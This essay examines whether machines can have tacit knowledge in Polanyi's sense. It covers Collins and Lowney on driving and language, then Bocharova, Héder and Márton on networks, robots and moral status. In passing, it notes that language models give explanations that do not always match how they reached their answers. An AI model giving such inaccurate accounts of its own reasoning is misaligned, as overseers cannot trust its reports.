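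Lowney's main worry is that Collins's distinction between persons and machines will fail. Collins treats the body as a mechanism and society as something separate, with nothing in between. He calls this position "Social Cartesianism", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Lowney expects anyone who accepts this account of the body to assume that science will eventually explain society in the same way. He prefers Polanyi's series of levels, in which language grows out of bodily skills but has principles of its own. He would also reorder Collins's kinds of knowledge, with bodily skill at the bottom, then ordinary command of a language, then expertise in particular crafts, and at the top the practical wisdom of knowing the right thing to do in any social situation.

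Collins replied that Lowney had confused kinds of knowledge with kinds of activity. A master baker uses all three kinds of knowledge at once. Machines can take over much of his work, but not his judgment of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, which is collective knowledge. A fighter could win by smashing his opponent's head with a baseball bat, but this would be the wrong move for reasons that are also collective.

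This answers the example of the baker but not that of the fighter. Lowney was asking how a body responds well to a strike it has never encountered, and the ban on baseball bats has nothing to do with that. A cat fighting another cat can do the same without any rules. Collins would presumably call the cat's improvisation mechanical. If he is right, machines can improvise too, and Lowney's example doesn't support reserving bodily creativity for living things.

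Polanyi would have disagreed about the cat, because he credited animals and infants with tacit powers. In *Personal Knowledge* he wrote that animals have an urge to gain intellectual control over the situations they face. This suggests another way to separate machines from living things: a cat wants to get out of the fight unhurt, while a robot pursues a goal that people gave it. That difference would remain however well the robot performed. But it is a difference in wanting, and a defender of Polanyi would still have to explain why something that wants nothing for itself cannot know anything.

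On whether science could explain society, Collins says only that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He compares society to gravity as Newton understood it, mysterious but with obvious effects, and allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. His line between persons and machines therefore rests more on a forecast about research than on a principle about machines.

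### Driving in traffic

Driving is a useful test because it combines bodily skill with constant dealings with other people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, described five stages a driver passes through from beginner to expert. A learner may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, whereas an expert just changes gear. Lowney places Dreyfus with Maurice Merleau-Ponty among the philosophers who distinguished this bodily knowledge from knowledge in the form of statements. Dreyfus thought the human body set people apart from computers.

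Collins regards the lack of a human body as a practical problem, because a machine made of other materials could in principle do what a driver's body does, though its program might be impossibly long. He criticizes Dreyfus's stages for ignoring the difference between bodily and social expertise. He uses driving in China to show how one activity can call on several kinds of tacit knowledge. A driver who moves there from Britain can already steer and brake, but has to learn what the people around her expect when she changes lanes. Dreyfus's theory would therefore lead one to expect a machine to have trouble handling a car expertly, whereas Collins's suggests the trouble would lie in dealing with other people.

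Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, and in the company's own comparisons its cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence against the idea that expert driving needs a human body.

It also counts against a simple version of Collins's view. City streets are full of people who hesitate at the kerb, edge out of side roads and double-park, and a car that could not cope with most of this would not finish its rides. Collins could reply that people make up for a machine's failings without noticing, which he calls "repair". Other drivers may wait for a hesitant taxi or go round it, and we can't tell from the number of completed rides how often they do. But people also repair one another's driving, so repair is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower rate of injury crashes.

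Collins would expect driverless cars to have trouble in rarer situations, where a driver has to understand what other people are doing. Suppose highway patrol cars spread out across a freeway and slow down to hold back the traffic behind them. A human driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock will usually grasp that the police are stopping everyone, including her. Skill at steering doesn't help her do this, because she needs to know what police are for. A driverless car that tried to pass them would seem to have treated them as slow traffic.

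Even so, such a mistake would be weak evidence that machines cannot acquire social knowledge. Human drivers sometimes misread the police too, and the car's training might have included too few roadblocks of this kind, since they are rare. If more examples fixed the problem, that would show that a machine can learn collective knowledge, though less easily than steering. Collins could reply that the car would still depend on conventions that people made, but by his own account every human driver depends on them too.

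### Fluency without a society

Conversation is a harder test for Collins than driving, because he places collective knowledge largely in language. Lowney reports that Collins thinks a person can master the language of a craft without practising it, and that blind people can speak well about colour. On this view, an individual needs very little of the usual human body to share in what the group knows. Collins also proposed recognising a machine with tacit knowledge by whether it responds fluently, with the right words, to whatever people say to it.

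When Lowney wrote his review, no machine came close. Large language models now converse fluently on most subjects, and they learned to do so mainly from text. Dreyfus's followers can reply that these models have no bodies, but Collins has given up that reply. If what a society knows is mostly in its language, then a network trained on an enormous amount of it is about as well placed to learn what the society knows as a machine could be. Its makers also trained it without the scientific explanation of society that Collins was waiting for.

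Another of Collins's reasons for denying that machines know anything is that they "do not share our social and intentional life". A model may explain correctly why a joke would be cruel at a particular funeral, but it has never attended a funeral and will not lose a friend by telling the joke. This difference is real, but it is separate from fluency. Collins had offered his claim about collective knowledge as a "hostage to fortune", one that events could prove false. If a machine must share human life before its fluency counts, it is no longer clear what a machine could say or do to prove him wrong.

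Collins came close to seeing the difficulty in 2011. He admitted that he wanted to study knowledge as stuff, apart from human experience, while also saying that only humans are knowers, and that he had not found a way to reconcile the two. Language models make the problem pressing, because if knowledge is stuff that people pass on in words, the models seem to have received a good deal of it. But if only a participant in human life can know, then knowledge is not just stuff, and Collins needs something like the personal knowing he had left to Polanyi.

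## Readings that find tacit knowing in learning machines

Charles Lowney thinks people should stop drawing lines between themselves and machines. In "The Rise of the Machine", a book chapter that he shortened in 2026, he recalls that Dreyfus and Collins both expected that computers would never drive in traffic. He argues that anyone who defends such a line will have to keep moving it as engineers make progress. He looks instead at what people share with machines, and finds that neural networks have much the same structure as tacit knowing. He does not think this reduces people to machinery, because he thinks nobody can fully turn that structure into explicit rules, whether in a person or a network.

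### Clues, connections and practice

Lowney compares a network's inputs to Polanyi's subsidiary clues, and its output to the whole that a person sees through them. His example is a portrait of the civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells, which the artist Helen Marshall composed from photographs of women and pamphlets. A viewer who looks closely at one photograph loses sight of Wells, and one who looks closer still sees only patches of colour. Lowney thinks a network similarly combines parts into a whole when it learns the word "coffee". It receives many instances of the word, none of which amounts to the concept, and its connections turn them into an output that works as a symbol for coffee.

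He also matches training to bodily practice. Engineers usually train a network by *backpropagation*, which works out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. For example, a network might have one connection, which multiplies its input by a strength of w = 0.5. For the input 2 it gives 1, when the right answer is 3. If the error is measured as E = ½(2w − 3)², its slope with respect to w is 2(2w − 3), or −4, so a larger w would reduce the error. The program raises w by a tenth of 4, to 0.9, and the output rises to 1.8. In a network with many layers, the program works back from the output to find a slope for every connection, then repeats the procedure on further examples.

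Lowney compares the network's training with that of a martial artist who tries for months to put hip power into a punch and one day finds that he can. Both improve through small corrections and end up with an ability that nobody has put into words. But the martial artist's teacher can only say something like "more hip", while backpropagation gives an exact correction for every connection, so the network's training is far more explicit.

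Training a network on confirmed answers also requires someone to know the right answers beforehand. Lowney notes that Polanyi distinguished technical invention, in which people know the goal and work back to the means, from intuition, in which they do not yet know the goal. Such training resembles technical invention. To account for intuition, Lowney turns to dynamical systems, which can settle into stable patterns, or "attractors", that no programmer chose. Attractors may explain how a network surprises its makers, but settling into one does not require intention, since a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl without it.

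### What a hidden layer hides

Collins holds that a machine that performs a skill makes the skill explicit. Lowney replies that a network only mirrors the skill, because much of the processing happens in hidden layers, the units between input and output, where programmers can't directly see what each unit is for. Any rule they state about the network's behaviour describes it after the fact, and they have to keep adding exceptions. He borrows the term "dimension shift" from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky for the mismatch between the concepts people use to describe a network's behaviour and the quantities the network works with. He sees a similar mismatch when an expert examines his own clues and always misses some.

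However, a layer is called hidden only because it is neither input nor output, and some hidden layers are easy to interpret. For example, a network can use two hidden units to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. One hidden unit fires if at least one switch is on, the other fires if both are, and the output fires if the first unit does and the second doesn't. Neither switch alone determines the output, so it depends on the two jointly, as Lowney requires, but one sentence is still enough to describe the whole network.

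Large networks are much harder to read, but researchers are making progress. Nick Cammarata estimates in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026) that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job. Even if he is right, knowing each neuron's job doesn't by itself explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Still, his estimate is a reason not to assume that what people cannot read today is impossible to read.

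An engineer can also copy a trained network in full, as with the robot that learned to ride a bicycle. The network is therefore specifiable in a way that Polanyi's X-ray professor, whom nobody can copy, is not. Lowney could instead rely on Polanyi's stronger claim that even a complete specification would not amount to the knowledge, but then it would not matter whether the hidden layers are readable.

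Lowney uses a second argument against the objection that networks run on ordinary digital computers. He says that even if a network were nothing more than its digital steps, it would still be a machine, and physics alone isn't enough to tell a working machine from a broken one. He extends this argument to sieves. But if a sieve is irreducible to physics in this sense, irreducibility is no reason to think that networks in particular resemble a knowing person.

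Lowney thinks present machines mimic tacit knowing without "dwelling in" their clues, and he does not claim that they know anything. He thinks people still supply nearly all the meaning of both the input and the output. In his view, living things have purposes of their own, so some differences in their surroundings matter to them. He allows that consciousness might one day arise in other materials, but thinks it would need a suitable body, social life and some independence.

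### The jump at cycle 18,000

Jean Bocharova had already compared Polanyi with connectionism in *The Emergence of Mind* (2015), published in *Tradition and Discovery*. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi rejected "neural models" of the mind because he assumed that they work by fixed operations on symbols. Bocharova replies that this assumption fits a conventional computer program but not a network whose connections change as it is trained on examples. She suggests that a trained network's connection strengths may count as an operational principle in Polanyi's sense. They would then control what the untrained network left open, much as a watch's design controls what the laws of mechanics leave open.

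Bocharova's best evidence is a network that researchers trained to tell whether the sum of a sequence was odd or even. After 17,999 training cycles it had not found the general principle, but on the next cycle it answered every case correctly. Another network, which learned vocabulary, improved in spurts rather like those of children at around 22 months. She compares such jumps to the gap that Polanyi thought a scientist crosses in making a discovery, though she notes that the learning procedure made only small adjustments throughout.

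The small adjustments may be the whole explanation. If a program counts any output above 0.5 as "odd", a change from 0.49 to 0.51 can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the jump from wrong to right comes partly from how people score the network. Trained connections also don't control a network more tightly than random ones, since either set determines what it will do. The trained set differs by producing the answers that the researchers defined as right.

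Bocharova thinks the main difference is instead striving, which she does not find in the networks. Polanyi compared the growth of an embryo to a marble rolling down a hilly landscape, and connectionists use the same picture for a network whose errors shrink during training. But Polanyi thought that at some point an *active centre* takes over, a self that chooses its direction and strives towards something it only dimly foresees. Bocharova doubts that connectionists could explain this striving except as more rolling downhill. She concludes that people who look only at the mechanics will miss the person.

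### Robots on a level with animals

Mihály Héder finds an active centre in machines. In 2012 he and Daniel Paksi argued that autonomous robots have tacit knowledge, and their 2018 article on non-human knowledge discusses the view of animals that this claim depends on. According to Héder, Polanyi thought that all animals, down to the amoeba, have tacit knowledge and a centre that coordinates what they do. In this view, people differ from other animals because they can put part of their knowledge into language.

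Héder and Paksi locate a robot's active centre at the point where information from its sensors and control of its movements come together. They add that the robot is emergent, as Polanyi thought all machines were, and that it can explain little or nothing of what it does. They conclude that it is a tacit knower at least on the level of animals.

This argument depends mostly on the active centre. A robot's inability to explain itself doesn't show that it knows anything, since a stone can't explain itself either. It shows only that anything the robot does know is tacit. Emergence doesn't help much, because Polanyi's example of a watch has it too. Héder describes the centre as coordinating, whereas Bocharova describes it as striving. A lift's controller coordinates calls from every floor to direct the car, but few people would say that it knows the building. Héder could accept the lift as a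 very low case of tacit knowing, since he reads Polanyi's scale of tacit powers as gradual, but the claim about robots would then be much less surprising.

The comparison with animals fits language models badly. They can produce long explanations of their answers, though these don't always match how they reached them. In Polanyi's account, language comes last and builds on bodily powers that people inherited from other animals. A language model has language without that inheritance, so it is hard to say whether it ranks above or below an animal.

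The claim came up again when Héder submitted a dissertation on AI ethics for the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' higher doctorate. One of his examiners, the philosopher Miklós Márton, objected that riding a bicycle does not prove tacit knowledge, because some riders, human or not, might do it by explicit knowledge. In his written reply to the examiners, *Válasz az MTA Doktora dolgozatomra kapott opponensi kérdésekre és kritikákra* (2026), Héder grants that someone might ride clumsily by calculating every move. But he argues that calculating is itself a skill, and if the rider performed it by further calculation, the series would have to end in nerves and muscles that don't handle symbols.

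This explains well why no person can act on explicit knowledge alone, but it doesn't show that the robot knows anything. The series ends in nerves and muscles, which work without knowing how to ride, and every part of the robot might work that way. Héder thinks critics have the harder case to make, since anyone who credits the robot with explicit knowledge has to suppose that it attends to its program. He compares the program to an insect's genes, which the insect doesn't read either. But Márton could deny that the robot has either tacit or explicit knowledge. Héder says the strongest objection would be to reserve personal knowledge for living things, and replies that Polanyi counted organisms as a kind of machine.

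### The computer and its model

In his article on robots, Héder accuses many critics of AI of a "deceptive substitution". Polanyi used the phrase for people who officially give up a belief but keep it under another name, such as Marxists who denounced morality with moral passion. Héder says these critics replace the physical computer with an abstract model of it and then mistake the model's limits for the computer's. His examples are John Searle's argument that computers have syntax but no semantics, and Roger Penrose's version of the Gödel argument.

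Héder supports the charge with an exercise from programming classes. A teacher hands out a program on paper, and the students run it in their heads to work out what it would print. While they do this, a model of a computer describes what their brains are doing, but nobody concludes that a student is that model.

Héder thinks Polanyi sometimes made the same mistake, notably when he dismissed Turing's question by treating computers as deductive systems. At other times Polanyi was more careful. Héder quotes a passage from *Personal Knowledge* in which Polanyi, after arguing that the mind exceeds a machine for logical inference, admits that he still has to face the wider problem of automatic gunsights and robot pilots.

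Márton denied that there was any mistake. In his examiner's report, *Hivatalos bírálói vélemény Héder Mihály „Az MI etika új hullámai”*, he wrote that "Turing machine" (Turing's abstract model of a computer) names a function that a physical object can perform. Héder had written that nobody has a Turing machine in his pocket. Márton replied that one might as well say that nobody has furniture in his room, only chairs and tables.

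Héder answered that real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so without new input it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a larger machine could detect the repetition. Some limits on Turing machines therefore don't apply to real computers. He added that even this finite model leaves things out, since a driverless car keeps checking its speedometer instead of relying on a calculated speed.

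Héder is right about the mathematics, and this is enough to block arguments that need an endless tape. But Márton also asked why a computer's physical details should matter to whether it is intelligent, and the answer to that question is less convincing. A network that reads X-rays gives nearly the same results on different makes of chip, so the electrical details seem to matter little to its diagnoses. The speedometer matters more, because it connects the car to the road. It supports the view that any description of what a machine can do should include how it interacts with the world. Critics of a purely abstract model could accept this without granting that the car knows anything.

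### Trusting an impression

If abstract models mislead, people need another way to find out what an AI is. Héder proposes starting from the assumption that people recognise other minds fairly well on average. He wants them to study AI patiently rather than rely on first impressions, as a zoologist may study the behaviour and body of one species for a whole career, or as people get to know their pets over months and years. He also wants them to check their impressions against the AI's code and hardware. He thinks Turing's test hampers the investigator for no good reason by hiding the machine.

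GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, strikes Héder as a tireless and creative agent that serves thousands of users at once, wants to please them and cannot refuse a request. It sits in a server room with no senses beyond its network connection, and seems to him to have no emotions. He writes that tricking it or straining its abilities "feels wrong, so it could be indeed wrong", and that working with it patiently might be right. He hopes that people who study AI will compare such impressions and work out what they owe it, just as people who set out to study animals have often ended up protecting them.

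However, a company can manufacture these impressions. Héder infers that ChatGPT feels no frustration partly because it shows none, even to angry users. But developers train chatbots to stay polite, so it would probably seem calm even if it were frustrated. Héder concedes that someone could build a machine to fake suffering, and says that investigators with access to the code could find this out. A trained network's manner of speaking, though, comes largely from its connection strengths and need not appear in the code, so investigators would have to be able to interpret the network itself. Progress of the kind Cammarata reports would therefore support Héder's claim that faking can be detected, although it weakens Lowney's argument from hidden layers.

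Evolution supports Héder's proposal less than he thinks. People may well have evolved to judge one another, and perhaps dogs and wolves, with some accuracy, because mistakes could harm them, but they did not evolve among chatbots. Héder also calls the development of AI evolutionary, since designers keep testing and improving their machines, and training repeatedly fits a model to a measure of success. But a network in training doesn't have offspring or have to keep itself alive, and its designers choose the measure. Such selection can make a network very skilled without giving it any needs of its own.

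Héder's portrait is also out of date. The Claude model that directed about sixty copies of itself in its work on the Riemann hypothesis was doing much more than answering one request after another. Héder calls the portrait only one person's mental image, so he can revise it. But a zoologist can spend a career on one species because the species stays much the same, whereas an AI company may replace its model before anyone has got to know it.

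Márton raised a related objection, that trust in Polanyi's sense depends on a tradition people enter through long training, and that no stable tradition of dealing with AI exists yet. Héder called this a very good argument. He replied that people have had about seventy years to get to know AI in general but only four or five to get to know generative AI, so the study may be premature but not impossible. He added that shared biology helps people understand animals, but they have no shared biology with AI. He wrote that if one accepts all this, the part of his chapter that remains defensible is more like an attitude.

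The dissertation makes a further moral argument that does not rely on impressions. Héder holds that wrongly granting moral status to an AI is much less bad than wrongly denying it, so if an AI behaves like a being with moral status, those who would deny it that status bear the burden of proof. Márton answered that granting it could change the world greatly and perhaps for the worse. Héder replied that it might equally benefit millions of artificial agents, but they can benefit only if things can go well or badly for them, which is the point in dispute. His stronger argument is that a person unsure whether he has a duty can act as if he does, to be safe, provided that he breaks no other duty. Being patient with a chatbot usually breaks no other duty, but refusing to switch one off might.

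### The discussion of March 2026

The Polanyi Society discussed Lowney's chapter online on 14 March 2026. It gave participants his shortened version of the chapter and a two-page summary that Claude wrote and Lowney adjusted. The Society's *Questions* for the meeting quotes the summary's statement that current AI "mimics but doesn't truly 'dwell in' its processes", and asks whether this reflects the "unformalized supplements" that a human user provides.

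On that suggestion, it is the user who dwells in the words. People who read Claude's summary relied on its words to think about Lowney's argument, which they could do whether or not Claude had understood the chapter. This explains how a machine without understanding could still be useful. But readers rely on a person's summary in the same way, so they can't tell from their own contribution whether the writer understood anything.

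The Society also asked whether today's AI systems are "actually simulating a mind". The answer depends largely on what dwelling means. If dwelling in clues means relying on them to arrive at something else, an X-ray network does at least something similar, since it uses many intermediate values to reach a diagnosis and reports none of them. For Lowney, a creature that dwells in its clues also experiences them, and their meaning matters to it. He grants that networks have a structure much like that of tacit knowing but denies that they dwell in anything, so on his account a similar structure is not enough to show that they do.
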